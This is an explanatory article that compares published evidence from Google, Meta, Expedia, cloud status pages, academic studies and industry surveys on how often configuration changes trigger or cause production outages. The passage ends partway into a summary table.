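# Configuration changes as a leading cause of production outages

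## What counts as a configuration change and how it reaches production

A large online service, such as a search engine or a social network, runs copies of the same programs on thousands of machines. The behavior of those programs depends on their code, which engineers write and then build into a finished program, or binary, and on their configuration, which is the values, rules or data that a program reads while running. Configuration usually includes the address of a database, for example, and the list of countries where a new feature works. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter for the engineers who keep services running, defines configuration loosely as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior", but programs change configuration too. At Facebook (now Meta), automated tools regularly changed settings to shift traffic between regions, according to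 *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, the blogger acolyer's summary of a 2015 paper by the company's engineers.

Production is the set of machines that serve real users. A configuration push sends changed configuration to those machines, while a binary push, or code release, installs a new build of the program itself. Either kind of push can start an outage, a period in which the service fails or runs badly for its users. Engineers may then write a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions that limited it, its causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Most of what outsiders know about why services fail comes from these documents.

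### Why services keep configuration apart from code

Engineers change configuration instead of code mainly because it is faster. A code change requires rebuilding and reinstalling the program, and Google presents configuration as the easier way to alter a system when that process would take too long.

Engineers often use configuration changes to launch features. A feature flag is a switch that a program checks as it runs to decide whether a given user gets a feature. O'Reilly's *Deployment and Release* explains how flags let engineers install half-finished work without showing it to anyone. In 2015, Facebook used a tool named Gatekeeper for this. Engineers released new code in a disabled state, then turned it on for themselves, for a rising percentage of employees, for perhaps 5% of users in one region, and finally for everyone. If something went wrong, they could turn the feature off immediately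 without a new release.

Configuration also directs traffic. As acolyer recounts, a configuration change at Facebook could move users away from a failing group of machines or disable features that used too much computing power. Engineers could use one to start collecting extra monitoring data while they looked for a fault. Ordinary tuning is done through configuration too, such as setting how much memory a program may use or how many tasks it runs at once. The best values change with load, and engineers want to try new ones without rebuilding the program.

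These uses explain why companies do not route every setting through the code process. For example, an engineer responding to an incident can't wait hours to divert traffic. But Google warns that a single option can transform what a system does, and that configuration often lives in an environment that is untested or can't be tested. The chapter describes the ideal configuration as no configuration at all, with the system working out the right settings itself.

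### One mistake, two routes

Suppose a shop's website asks a separate payment service to charge a customer's card and waits up to 30 seconds for an answer, a limit called a timeout. Four answers in five arrive within a second, but the rest take five to ten seconds because some banks run an extra check. If an engineer cuts the timeout to 3 seconds to make the site feel quicker, one purchase in five will fail.

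If the number is in the source code, a second engineer reviews the edit first. Google's *Release Engineering* reports that almost all changes to the company's code need this review. A reviewer who knows about the slow banks would object, but the edit will look small and tidy to one who doesn't.

The build then turns the source code into a binary. It doesn't catch the mistake, since 3 is as valid a number as 30. Google's systems also run unit tests, which check single pieces of code, each time an engineer submits a change and again on the exact version chosen for release. Further tests run the whole packaged program in a separate environment. Any of these tests could expose the short timeout if it included a slow payment service, but a stand-in that answers instantly would hide the mistake. The package carries a unique version label and a signature, so engineers can tell which build is running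 and find the previous one.

The program then reaches real customers, though usually not all of them. In a staged rollout, a change goes to a growing share of machines or users, with checks between the steps. The first small group is called the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the method as a comparison between the canary and the control, the group that hasn't received the change. In its example, a change makes 20% of requests fail, but the canary takes only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. This reduces the blast radius, the share of users or systems that one bad change can harm, by a factor of twenty. A graph of errors across the whole site might not show that 1% among the usual noise, so engineers need separate figures for the two groups. At the shop, those figures would show the canary failing a fifth of its payments and the control almost none. The engineers would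 then do a rollback, which returns the canary machines to the earlier version and its 30-second wait.

Releasing code takes time. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool that installs software across Meta's machines. A common plan updates 1% of a service's running copies, then 10%, then the rest. After each phase, the tool waits and checks signals such as errors, memory use and user activity. If a check fails, the tool by default returns the service to the old version. For regular services, installation took a median of about 38 minutes, not counting the earlier build and tests. Among Meta's largest services, the slowest 1% of installations took 52 hours or more. Many simple services at Meta, however, update in a single phase.

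Now put the timeout in a configuration file instead. How fast the change travels depends on how the program gets that file, and Google uses four arrangements:

- The file ships in the same package as the binary, so a new value needs a new package and takes the slow road with the code.
- The file ships in a package of its own, which engineers can rebuild and install without touching the binary.
- Engineers edit the file in the main source repository and then apply it to the running system. A program that nobody updates keeps using the old value, so the file and the live service can drift apart.
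- The file sits in an external store, and the program reads it while running.

The last arrangement is the quickest. Under it, the shop's engineer would change the payment timeout from 30 to 3 and save. The file would pass a syntax check because it is well formed. A semantic check tests whether a value makes sense. Google gives the example of a setting that asks for a thousand times more memory than the machine has because the author misread the units. A rule that the payment timeout must exceed the slowest normal response would block the shop's change, but only if someone had already written that rule.

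A second person may then review the change. Google requires review for configuration under all four arrangements, and Facebook required it in 2015. At a company without this requirement, an engineer can enter the new value in an internal web page without anyone else seeing it. A store with version history then records the old value, the new value and who changed it, which makes rollback quick but does not catch the error.

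The change then has to reach the machines that use it. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* describes one system for doing this. Every machine runs a proxy, a small program that subscribes to the files its applications need. The proxies form a tree, and each passes updates to the few below it, so no central server has to supply millions of machines by itself. The design requires updates to arrive in under five seconds. The shop's website reads the value 3 from its proxy and applies it to the next purchase. A program can be written to reject a setting it cannot use and fall back on its last known good configuration, the most recent version that worked. But a timeout of 3 is a usable setting, so the program accepts it. Within seconds, a fifth of purchases are failing on every machine, and the only remaining safeguard is monitoring, which detects failed payments only after customers have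 been affected.

Configuration changes don't have to reach every server at once. Google asks that every change support gradual rollout and rollback. It also asks that a change revert automatically, or at least stop spreading, if it causes operators to lose control of the system, much as a desktop computer restores the old screen resolution unless the user confirms the new one. In Facebook's 2015 timings, most of the delay came from a test the company chose to run. A change spent about ten minutes in an automatic canary test, then took five seconds to enter the shared repository, another five for the distribution system to pick it up, and about four and a half to reach hundreds of thousands of servers. Without the canary test, the whole process would take around fifteen seconds.

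Meta has since built much of its operation around this machinery, using a configuration platform called Configerator. According to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a post by one of the Meta engineers who protect the platform from bad changes, over 99% of the company's thousands of services use it to read settings as they run. An update takes effect across more than a million servers within seconds. Thousands of employees make such changes as part of their regular work, and together with automated tools they produce several sets of changes per second at peak. The post adds that a change can expose a bug as fast as it can switch on a feature. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026) links a growing need for safeguards to the speed that AI gives developers.

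### Trigger and root cause

When the shop's payments fail, incident investigators usually distinguish the trigger from the root causes. The trigger is the event that set off the outage, in this case the new timeout. A root cause is an underlying weakness that let the trigger do harm, and one outage may have several. In Google's *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, Walcer, who leads the company's incident-management program, compares a root cause to a gas leak and a trigger to flipping a light switch. The leak can go on for hours without incident until somebody flips the switch.

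In the shop, the cut from 30 seconds to 3 is the switch, and the missing validation rule and the instant, universal distribution are part of the leak. Suppose the website's code also has a defect that charges the card a second time whenever a payment times out. No answer had ever taken 30 seconds, so that part of the program never ran. This is a dormant bug, a defect in released code that does nothing until some input or setting triggers it. Customers now pay twice, which took both the code error, which may be years old, and the configuration change made a minute ago.

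Postmortems at Google record both the root cause and the trigger. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, which describes a fictional failure of a Shakespeare search service, lists them in separate fields. The trigger in that example is a surge of visitors that exposes a latent bug, and nobody had pushed a change. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* also ranks triggers and root causes separately, and "configuration push" appears only among the triggers. The double charge at the shop could therefore be correctly counted as a configuration push in one ranking and a software fault in the other. A figure for outages "due to configuration" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts triggers or root causes.

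### Changes that are hard to classify

The boundary of configuration itself is less firm than the timeout example suggests. Google divides a system into software, the data it works with and its configuration, then concedes that the three are often far from clearly separated. Some configuration files contain working programs, and so do some databases. Several kinds of change are open to dispute:

- Flags that switch on code released earlier. The push alters one value, but what users meet is new code, perhaps for the first time.
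- Generated data files. A program might compile a list of suspicious internet addresses every few minutes and send it to every server. No person edits the file, yet it changes how the servers behave, just as a setting does.
- Machine-learning models. Grubic and colleagues describe services at Meta that receive a new model through a configuration change: the setting names the current version, and the machines then fetch gigabytes of data to match.
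- Access permissions. At Google, configuration files scattered through the codebase control who may approve changes to source code. Another company might hold the same permissions in a database behind an administrator's screen and never think of them as configuration.
- Commands typed during maintenance. An engineer can enter a new firewall rule directly on a live machine, with no file and no review. Google remarks that administrators commonly lock themselves out this way. The new rule is configuration by most definitions. A command that simply shuts down a network link is harder to place.
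- Detection rules. Facebook kept its definitions of abnormal behavior, which decide when an alarm goes off, in configuration. Security products rely on similar rules to recognize attacks, and a vendor may regard an update to them as data.

If configuration is defined broadly as the values, rules or data that a running program reads, nearly all of these changes qualify. People who compile outage statistics often use narrower categories that differ from one another. Google's list of triggers, for instance, has separate entries for configuration pushes and for processing pipelines, the chains of programs that transform data in bulk. A faulty generated file could plausibly fall under either. Two companies with identical outages could therefore attribute quite different shares of them to configuration if only one counts data updates and typed commands as configuration changes.

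## What companies' own counts say about the causes of outages

The best-known count of what sets off outages comes from Google, which sampled thousands of its own postmortems from 2010 to 2017. These were the most common triggers:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Binary push (new program release) | 37% |
| Configuration push | 31% |
| Shift in how users behave | 9% |
| Pipeline that processes data | 6% |
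| Change involving a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual decline in performance | 5% |
| Management of capacity | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

New program releases are the most common trigger, with configuration changes six percentage points behind. Google calls these the top eight triggers, but their shares add up to 100%, so it may have excluded rarer triggers before calculating the percentages.

The five most common root causes, by contrast, do not include configuration. Software comes first, at 41.35%, followed by failures in the development process (20.23%), complex behavior of the system as a whole (16.90%), the planning of deployments (6.74%) and network failures (2.75%).

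One outage, such as the shop's double charge, can count as a configuration push in the first ranking and a software fault in the second. An investigator could instead give its root cause as development process failure, because nobody had written a rule to reject the value, or deployment planning, because the change went to every machine at once.

Google hasn't published how the two tables line up, but some arithmetic gives a lower limit. The five root-cause categories cover about 88% of outages, which leaves 12% for everything else. Configuration pushes triggered 31%. Even if all of the leftover 12% began with a configuration push, another 19% of outages must have begun with one and had a root cause in the five listed categories. So at least three-fifths of the outages that configuration set off went down as software, process, complexity, planning or network problems. (This assumes that both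 tables cover the same outages and count each one once.)

The tables have limits as evidence. Google designed the categories to find targets for improvement, and different categories would give different shares. Outsiders can't reclassify the outages because the postmortems are private. The newest postmortem is about nine years old.

### The 70% statement and Google's network counts

An older Google text, *Introduction*, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. It is the first chapter of a 2016 book on how the company runs its services. The Google vice president who wrote it founded the group of engineers responsible for that work. He gives no sample, period or data for the number.

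The two kinds of push in the trigger table add up to 68%, close to the 70% figure. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the table covers several years before the book came out and both figures may rest partly on the same postmortems. The chapter also uses "change" loosely, at one point including a new type of user traffic. Adding the table's 9% for user behavior would bring the total to 77%. The 70% covers code and configuration together, so it can't support a claim about configuration alone.

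Google's networks show a similar pattern. In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) analyzed all 103 postmortems Google wrote about network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a management operation, such as a software upgrade, a configuration change or the replacement of components.

The researchers acknowledge that an operation in progress during a failure isn't necessarily its cause, and they had to use judgment to sort the failures. For example, if a link broke during planned maintenance that should have been safe, they classed the failure as a hardware problem rather than a maintenance one. They also attributed nearly 35 of the failures to software bugs, in categories that overlap with the others.

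A later count gives a somewhat lower share. *CAPA*, a paper by Liu, Scott and colleagues on the system Google built to make network changes safer, attributes at least 58% of outages in Google's data-center networks since 2018 to management operations. That figure doesn't isolate configuration either.

Facebook counted misconfiguration separately, at least for its data-center networks. *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook* reproduces figures from a study by Justin Meza, Tianyin Xu and colleagues that covers 2011 to 2018. Routine maintenance caused 17% of incidents, while misconfiguration and failing hardware caused 13% each. Bugs caused 12%, and accidents such as unplugging the wrong device caused 11%. Hardware's share is much larger here than in Google's trigger table, presumably because a count of network incidents includes faults that would not take down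 a whole service.

### Facebook's 16%

Facebook's published figure for configuration across its services is about half of Google's. The company's 2015 paper on its configuration tools examined three months of high-impact incidents and found that 16% were related to configuration management, according to *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the paper by Continuous Delivery 2.0.

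Facebook's engineers sorted the errors into three classes, which Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues (2024), in *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications*, also describe:

- Common mistakes, such as a typo or a value outside the permitted range. Automatic validation can catch many of these.
- Subtle errors, whose effects are hard to predict. A setting might look reasonable but slow the service down under heavy load, or cause trouble in some distant part of the system.
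- Valid changes that expose a bug in the code. The new setting is correct, but it sends the program into a part that doesn't work.

Facebook counted some outages as configuration-related even though the configuration was correct and the bug was in the code. Google's root-cause table would probably list them under software. In one case in the summary, an engineer ignored a failed canary test and pushed a change. The change exposed a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and programs began to crash.

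Facebook's 16% and Google's 31% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Facebook handled configuration twice as well. Facebook looked at serious incidents in a single quarter and counted those "related to configuration management", while Google sampled seven years of postmortems and counted outages "triggered by a configuration push".

Later papers have repeated the 16% more loosely. Ranković and colleagues quote one that attributes 16% of Facebook's production incidents to misconfiguration, "including the worst-ever outage", which happened in March 2019. This is probably the 2015 figure, which can't include an outage from 2019. The quoted paper also ranks misconfiguration as the second-largest cause of disruption in one of Google's main services, which agrees with configuration's place in the trigger table.

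### Fewer changes, fewer incidents

All of these counts depend on someone deciding what caused each outage, but Facebook also published evidence that avoids this problem. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) plotted the dates of incidents that broke the company's internal reliability targets. These incidents happened substantially less often on weekends, even though site traffic was steady all week. Over one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were Christmas week and the week when employees had to write reviews of their colleagues.

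The drop in incidents during review week is stronger evidence than the drop at Christmas, because Christmas could change how people use Facebook, while users don't know when its engineers are doing reviews. The incidents also set off automatic alerts, so the quiet periods probably weren't caused by having fewer staff to notice problems. Maurer concludes that the infrastructure mostly repairs itself when machines fail, and that people making changes are a major source of problems.

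Configuration changes followed the same weekly pattern. Continuous Delivery 2.0 reports that Facebook's main configuration tool still handled about a third as many changes on weekends as on its busiest weekday, and that programs made 39% of all changes. But engineers presumably released less code on weekends too, so the weekly pattern can't distinguish the effects of configuration changes from those of code releases. Most of Maurer's incidents were too minor for users to notice, so the pattern is good evidence that changes cause incidents in general but much weaker evidence about what causes the largest ones.

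### Three answers from one company

The share of outages linked to changes can vary a lot even within one company. Allamaraju (2019), in *Incidents*, analyzed failures at Expedia Group, which runs travel websites. In his first set of just over 100 critical incidents, a change had preceded more than two-thirds.

That is a loose test at a company that makes a few thousand changes every working day. At 3,000 a day, a change occurs every 29 seconds on average, so some change precedes every incident. Allamaraju presumably counted only changes that could have mattered, but he doesn't explain how he identified them.

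His next analysis was more careful. Over several weeks in late 2018, he went through the logs and any postmortems for several hundred incidents and classified each incident by its trigger. He then weighted the results by the effect on customers. Changes now accounted for about a third of the impact, and software deployments made up about half of that. Configuration changes were only part of the remaining sixth or so of the total, which also included manual changes and A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users.

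Another fifth of the impact came from configuration drift, in which a machine gradually stops matching its intended configuration, often because someone altered it by hand and forgot to change it back. In one case, a network switch had drifted out of step with its partner. This caused no trouble until the partner failed months later and the drifted switch couldn't take over. A table of triggers might list this as a hardware failure, since nobody had pushed a change that day. If drift counts as a configuration problem, configuration's share of the impact at Expedia more than doubles.

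In over 40% of the incidents analyzed, the problem went away while people were still investigating. The causes of these incidents are unknown, so we can't tell how many were due to changes. Allamaraju notes that such incidents rarely get a postmortem, which means counts based on postmortems will tend to miss them.

By July 2019, Allamaraju had studied more than 1,500 incidents. His talk *If Only Production Incidents Could Speak* (Allamaraju, 2019) gave the share of customer impact from changes as about 70% in his first analysis, 35% in his second and 50% in his latest. His earlier article had described the first result as a share of incidents, not of impact. The three analyses covered different samples, and he had warned that a different sample might produce different triggers. Still, a range of 35% to 70% from one analyst at one company, within about a year, is a reason not to rely heavily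 on any single percentage.

### Is a configuration change riskier than a code release?

Configuration could appear in many outage reports simply because companies change it so often. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) calls this possibility a base rate illusion. The author, who had seen release tools being developed at Netflix, thinks instead that configuration really is more dangerous, partly because companies tend to build gradual rollout for code before they build it for configuration, and partly because engineers rarely write tests for configuration values. He offers these reasons as guesses and has no figures to counter the base-rate argument.

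In 2015, Facebook released front-end and back-end code three times a day each but changed configuration thousands of times a day, according to the blog Muratbuffalo's review of the company's paper. One release bundles the work of many engineers, while a configuration change may alter a single value, so counting individual code edits instead of releases would narrow the gap.

Google's trigger table doesn't give the total number of binary or configuration pushes, so calculating the risk per push requires invented numbers. Suppose a company makes 1,000 binary pushes and 10,000 configuration pushes in a year and has 100 outages, with triggers in the same proportions as Google's. Suppose also that the company releases code gradually, so an average outage from a binary push affects 2% of users for 50 minutes, while an average outage from a configuration push affects 40% of users for 30 minutes.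 If a "full-site minute" is one minute of complete failure for every user, the average binary-push outage equals 1 full-site minute and the average configuration-push outage equals 12.

| | Binary pushes | Configuration pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in a year (invented) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Outages triggered (Google's proportions) | 37 | 31 |
| Outages per 1,000 pushes | 37 | 3.1 |
| Full-site minutes per outage (invented) | 1 | 12 |
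| Full-site minutes in a year | 37 | 372 |
| Full-site minutes per 1,000 pushes | 37 | 37.2 |

In this example, a configuration push is about a twelfth as likely as a binary push to trigger an outage, but that result depends heavily on the assumed volumes. If the company made equal numbers of each, a configuration push would be 84% as likely to trigger one. If it made a hundred times as many configuration pushes as binary pushes, the figure would be less than 1%. With Google's proportions, a configuration push can be riskier than a binary push only if the company makes fewer configuration pushes than binary pushes, which seems unlikely at a large online service.

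In the table, configuration pushes cause fewer outages than binary pushes but ten times as much total harm, because their outages are more harmful on average. The expected harm of a single push is almost the same for both.

Which quantity matters depends on the decision. An engineer trying to end an outage needs the share of outages, because it suggests where to look first. For someone about to push a change, what matters is how likely that change is to cause an outage and how bad the outage could be. The total harm is more useful to a company choosing which safeguards to build, because a rare kind of failure may cause most of the damage.

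Outages can differ greatly in how much harm they do. Liu and colleagues measured serious packet loss in Google's data-center networks from 2018 to 2022, and found that a single outage in 2019 accounted for 73% of the total duration of incidents triggered by management operations. It began with a reconfiguration meant for one job scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines, but shut down network control software across a large number of zones. In a table that simply counts outages, this one and the failure that took Facebook offline in 2021 would each count the same as a brief local fault.

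Figures for the risk per change are harder to find. Allamaraju examined one batch of incidents covering six months at Expedia and found that about 5 in 10,000 changes had affected production. That figure combines changes to code, configuration and experiments.

Govindan and colleagues warn against calculating a similar rate for Google's networks. Staff scheduled 58 management operations in a typical week, or about 6,000 over two years. With nearly 70 failures during operations, that would give roughly one failure for every 86 operations. But Google wrote a postmortem only when a network failed in a new way, so repeat failures are missing and the real risk could be higher. The weekly count also leaves out some automated operations, which inflates the estimate.

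### Newer evidence from Meta

More recently, a Meta engineer reported on @Scale that larger issues triggered by configuration changes had become more frequent. Configuration's share of large issues began to fall after the company doubled the coverage of its automatic canary tests. Meta hasn't published the underlying counts, and the post doesn't give the share before or after, so readers can't tell how far it fell.

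Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast with two engineers who work on the safety of these changes, doesn't give a percentage either, but it does report that people and automated tools at Meta now send out thousands or tens of thousands of changes an hour. One of the engineers, Joe Romano, explains that the company used to focus on the chance that each change would cause a major incident, reasoning that Meta would probably be fine if that chance stayed about the same. AI tools have undermined this reasoning by increasing the number of changes.

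At Expedia's rate of 5 harmful changes in 10,000, a company making 3,000 changes a day would have one or two harmful ones daily. If AI tripled the number of changes, the company would have four or five, unless the risk of each change fell by two-thirds. Romano doubts that the additional code will be that much more reliable. He also expects incidents to take longer to diagnose when so many changes go out at once.

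One response that Meta is considering would make its future counts hard to compare with Google's. Engineers would wrap all new code in a condition controlled by configuration, so that they could turn it off within seconds if it failed. Romano calls this an unsolved problem, because doing it with today's tools would slow everyone down too much. A reader's comment on Surfing Complexity points out that when faulty code sits behind a feature flag, the outage begins when someone turns on the flag, so it is likely to be recorded as a configuration change. If Meta adopted this practice, a configuration push would trigger nearly every outage caused by new code, even if the code were no worse than before.

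## What outside studies of incident records found

Researchers outside these companies work mostly from status pages, where a provider tells customers that a service is failing and sometimes explains why. They read each report and assign it a cause, such as a code bug or a configuration error. Their results therefore depend heavily on how much the provider chose to explain.

### Cloud outages with a published cause

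In *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues found that configuration errors were the leading cause of cloud outages. Their archive covers failures of web, cloud and gaming services between 2007 and 2024. It combines operators' status pages with user complaints from sites such as Downdetector and with counts of people playing online games, where a sudden drop suggests a failure.

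The evidence on causes is much narrower, coming from reports that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020. The researchers used language models to extract simpler facts from the wider archive, but they read these reports themselves and sorted the outages into seven classes: configuration errors, code errors, network problems, overload, side effects of maintenance, failures of particular machines or clusters, and outside causes. Configuration errors were the most common, followed by overload and network problems.

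Configuration led other causes by the widest margin in outages that affected several regions at once. In single-region outages, overload and failing machines were also leading causes. This makes sense because a bad setting can spread to other regions, while a broken machine takes down only what runs on it.

However, the researchers excluded 122 events (45.69%) because the reports gave no cause, and another nine because the reports lacked other details. These figures imply a total of 267 events, so about 136 remained. The paper attributes "the majority" of these to configuration errors without giving a percentage. "The majority" may mean only the largest class, since the paper also describes single-region outages as having several leading causes.

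If configuration caused just over half of the 136, or 69, its share of all 267 events would be 26% if none of the omitted ones involved configuration and 75% if all of them did. It's hard to guess which is closer, because providers may explain these outages more often if a bad setting is easy to identify, or less often if they prefer not to admit to one. The study is good evidence that configuration ranks first among explained outages at these two providers, but weak evidence that it causes most outages.

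Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider at the time, is missing from the ranking because it stated a cause for only 2.1% of its events. Including it might have changed the result. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2023), an earlier thesis by one of the archive's authors, found that 45% of Azure's reported failures and 35% of Google Cloud's affected several regions, but only 11% of Amazon's did. If configuration errors mainly cause wide outages, they may account for a smaller share of Amazon's failures.

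Providers also differ in how much they report. In Cetin's data for 2018 to 2020, Google Cloud listed 442 failures on its status page, more than Azure or AWS. Complaints on Downdetector pointed to only 42 Google Cloud failures, fewer than for either rival, although the Google complaints start late in 2018. A provider that reports often will account for a large share of any pooled count. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a newer collection for testing tools that diagnose outages, takes 429 of its 950 reports from Atlassian, a maker of workplace software. It contains 911 root causes, proportionally far more than the archive, presumably because its builders favored reports that gave one.

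The web and cloud services in the archive failed more on weekdays than at weekends, and most outages from misconfiguration happened between the middle of Monday and midnight on Thursday. Talluri and colleagues suspect that new releases are the cause, because hardware and users don't change over a few days. Cetin suggests instead that businesses use cloud services less at weekends and so put less load on them. That explanation fits Maurer's incident data from Facebook less well, because traffic there was steady all week.

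### Serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's internal incident database rather than on what the company chose to publish. It covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models.

The database held hundreds of thousands of relevant incidents. To study causes, the team kept only those that were severe, had a detailed root-cause analysis and weren't false alarms. Company policy prevented the team from publishing how many incidents remained, so readers can't tell whether a gap of a few percentage points between two causes is meaningful. Two researchers classified the incidents independently and nearly always agreed, although the team reported their agreement from the most consistent of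 several rounds.

| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure (hardware, network, storage) | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operation errors | 12.7% |

The 24.5% for configuration has three parts:

- Misconfiguration (13.1%), in which an operator sets a wrong value. In one example, engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance.
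- Configuration updates (6.4%), in which a change to one component clashes with another. A new file might still use a parameter that the latest version has dropped.
- Missing or inadequate settings (5.0%). These include fixed limits, such as a timeout, that hold back the system when traffic surges.

Only the 6.4% figure refers explicitly to changes. A misconfiguration also begins when somebody enters a value, but that value, such as a fixed limit, can be harmless for months and then cause an incident on a day when nobody changed it. The study counts root causes, so its 24.5% measures something different from Google's 31%, which is based on triggers.

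The line between configuration and operation errors is also debatable. Chen and colleagues count the use of expired credentials, the secret keys with which one program proves its identity to another, as an operation error. Yet their paper reproduces an automatic alert that describes an expired-key problem as "a configuration issue". Under a broad definition of configuration, some of the 12.7% would count as configuration errors, and the total could reach 37% if all of it did. The researchers also assigned each incident only one cause, so if a bad setting exposed a bug, they had to choose whichever was more prominent in the record and the engineers' discussion.

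How engineers ended an incident is a poor guide to what caused it. They ended 6.3% of incidents by rolling back configuration and another 13.0% by fixing or adjusting it, but only 7.6% by fixing code. Some of those adjustments raised a limit to relieve a capacity shortage that configuration had not caused.

These services may not be typical of online services. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and they depend on large numbers of specialized processors. Worn-out or faulty hardware is partly why infrastructure ranked ahead of configuration as a cause of incidents.

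### Two analyses of public reports from Delft

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology put configuration lower. For *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, Bunschoten (2025) downloaded 979 of Google's public incident reports and kept the 258 that mentioned a "root cause". Overload was the most common cause, with 57 incidents, followed by code defects with 53 and configuration errors with 44. Another 38 had causes outside software, such as a power failure, and 10 involved incompatible versions. The remaining 56 reports were too vague to classify.

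Configuration errors make up 17% of Bunschoten's 258 reports, a total that includes the vague ones. Talluri and colleagues removed vague reports from their total, and doing the same here would raise configuration's share to 22%.

Some of the diagnoses may also be wrong. Bunschoten classified 50 reports by hand and used a language model for the other 208. In testing, the model chose the right cause 88% of the time. But the description it was given of a code defect included the words "could also be a rollout", while the description of a configuration error mentioned only wrong settings or parameters. The model could easily have classified a faulty configuration rollout as a code defect. With only 44 configuration errors in the sample, a few such mistakes would noticeably change the count.

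In the thesis, half of the configuration incidents took more than 4.1 hours to resolve, compared with 3.5 hours for code defects. Even if reversing a setting is quick, engineers first have to find the faulty one, and the damage may continue after they reverse it. The average was longer for code defects, at about 54 hours compared with 22 for configuration incidents, because a few code defects took a very long time to fix.

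Aldea (2025), in *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, used reports from many companies in the public Verica Open Incident Database. Most of the 1,268 reports were too short to be useful, so Aldea kept 348, nearly all from 2022, and then excluded planned maintenance, which left 301. A language model classified these reports. Its accuracy was over 80% when checked against 34 reports that Aldea had labeled by hand.

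Changes caused 162 of the 301 incidents, or 54%. Half of those changes were code deployments and 20% were configuration changes, so configuration changes caused about 11% of all the incidents. This is the lowest figure in any of these studies, but it covers only incidents that began with a change to configuration. Aldea classified underlying causes separately, and the top three were code defects, capacity shortages and "other". Configuration errors were among the remaining categories, which together account for only a fifth of incidents.

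Bunschoten also cites a study by Zhao and colleagues that looked only at incidents that began with a deliberate change. Configuration errors made up 31% of those incidents, the same percentage as in Google's trigger table. If changes cause 54% of all incidents, as in Aldea's sample, then 31% of those would be about 17% of the total. This matches Bunschoten's count, but the calculation is rough because it combines different samples.

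### Studies that start from misconfigurations

Other studies collect only misconfigurations, so they can't show what share of outages misconfigurations cause. In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) began with 168,054 user-raised issues about software such as the MySQL database and the Nginx web server. They searched for words related to configuration and kept 772 cases that users had solved by changing their settings. These two figures can't be used to calculate a share of outages, since most of the 168,054 issues were ordinary questions and bug reports.

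The study is more useful for judging which mistakes an automatic check could catch. In 171 cases the user had broken a rule built into the software, for example by misspelling the name of a setting or choosing two values that conflict. Another 272 involved something unavailable, such as a missing file or a blocked network port, and 100 involved missing or incompatible components. In the other 259, the user had misunderstood what a setting did or given it a valid value that didn't do what they wanted. The shop's 3-second timeout belongs in this last group, and 112 of the cases in it produced no clear symptom such as a crash. (The four counts add up to 802, so some cases may appear in more than one group.)

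Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not count valid settings that expose a bug in the code as configuration errors. Facebook's engineers had counted them, so the two studies define the term differently.

Yin and colleagues took a similar approach in 2011 with 546 misconfigurations in commercial and open-source systems. They sorted these into mistakes in individual parameters, compatibility problems and component problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues object that this scheme handles valid but unsuitable values badly. A memory limit set too low for a large dataset, for instance, would be classed as a component problem because the value itself was legal.

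Studies of whole outages go back further. In 2003, Oppenheimer and colleagues examined three large internet services and found that operators' mistakes were the biggest cause of failure in two of them. Configuration errors were the largest category of those mistakes. In 2016, Gunawi and colleagues published a study of seven years of news reports about 32 cloud services. According to Cetin, they traced many outages to flawed recovery, in which a system failed to notice a fault, failed to switch to its backup, or had a backup that didn't work. Such a flaw could itself be a configuration problem, as with the drifted network switch at Expedia.

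### What operators tell surveyors

Industry surveys ask people to recall what caused their outages, without requiring them to review incident reports. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, surveyed more than 450 operators in February and March 2026. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report that 41% of respondents with a significant network outage in the past three years blamed failures of configuration or change management. This was the most commonly cited cause of network outages, although the figure was nine percentage points lower than in 2025. Among respondents with a significant outage of IT systems or software, 51% blamed configuration or change management, and 53% blamed faults in software or firmware.

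The 51% is a share of respondents, not of outages. Each respondent could name up to three causes, and an operator with one configuration outage counts the same as an operator with ten. The published percentages for network outages add up to 199%, so configuration received about 21% of the answers shown. For IT systems and software the equivalent is 27%. The samples are also small, with 122 respondents answering the first question and 74 the second. "Change management" could also include a badly planned software upgrade, which most of the other studies would count as something else.

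Configuration looks much less important as a cause of data center outages. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 45% of operators who described their data center's most recent serious outage gave power as the main cause. A cloud company can often move its users to another site when one loses power, so an outage in Uptime's data might never appear on a status page.

Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of their own survey data as fair to good, confidential reports from individual sites as better still, and public sources, including news stories and company statements, as poor. The poor rating is a reason for caution about studies of public reports, though a detailed report on a provider's status page should be more reliable than a news story about the same outage.

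### Why the percentages differ

| Source | Unit counted | What counts as configuration | Unknown causes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talluri and colleagues | Azure and Google Cloud outages, 2020 | Configuration errors, separate from code and maintenance | Left out (46% of events) | Largest cause; no percentage |
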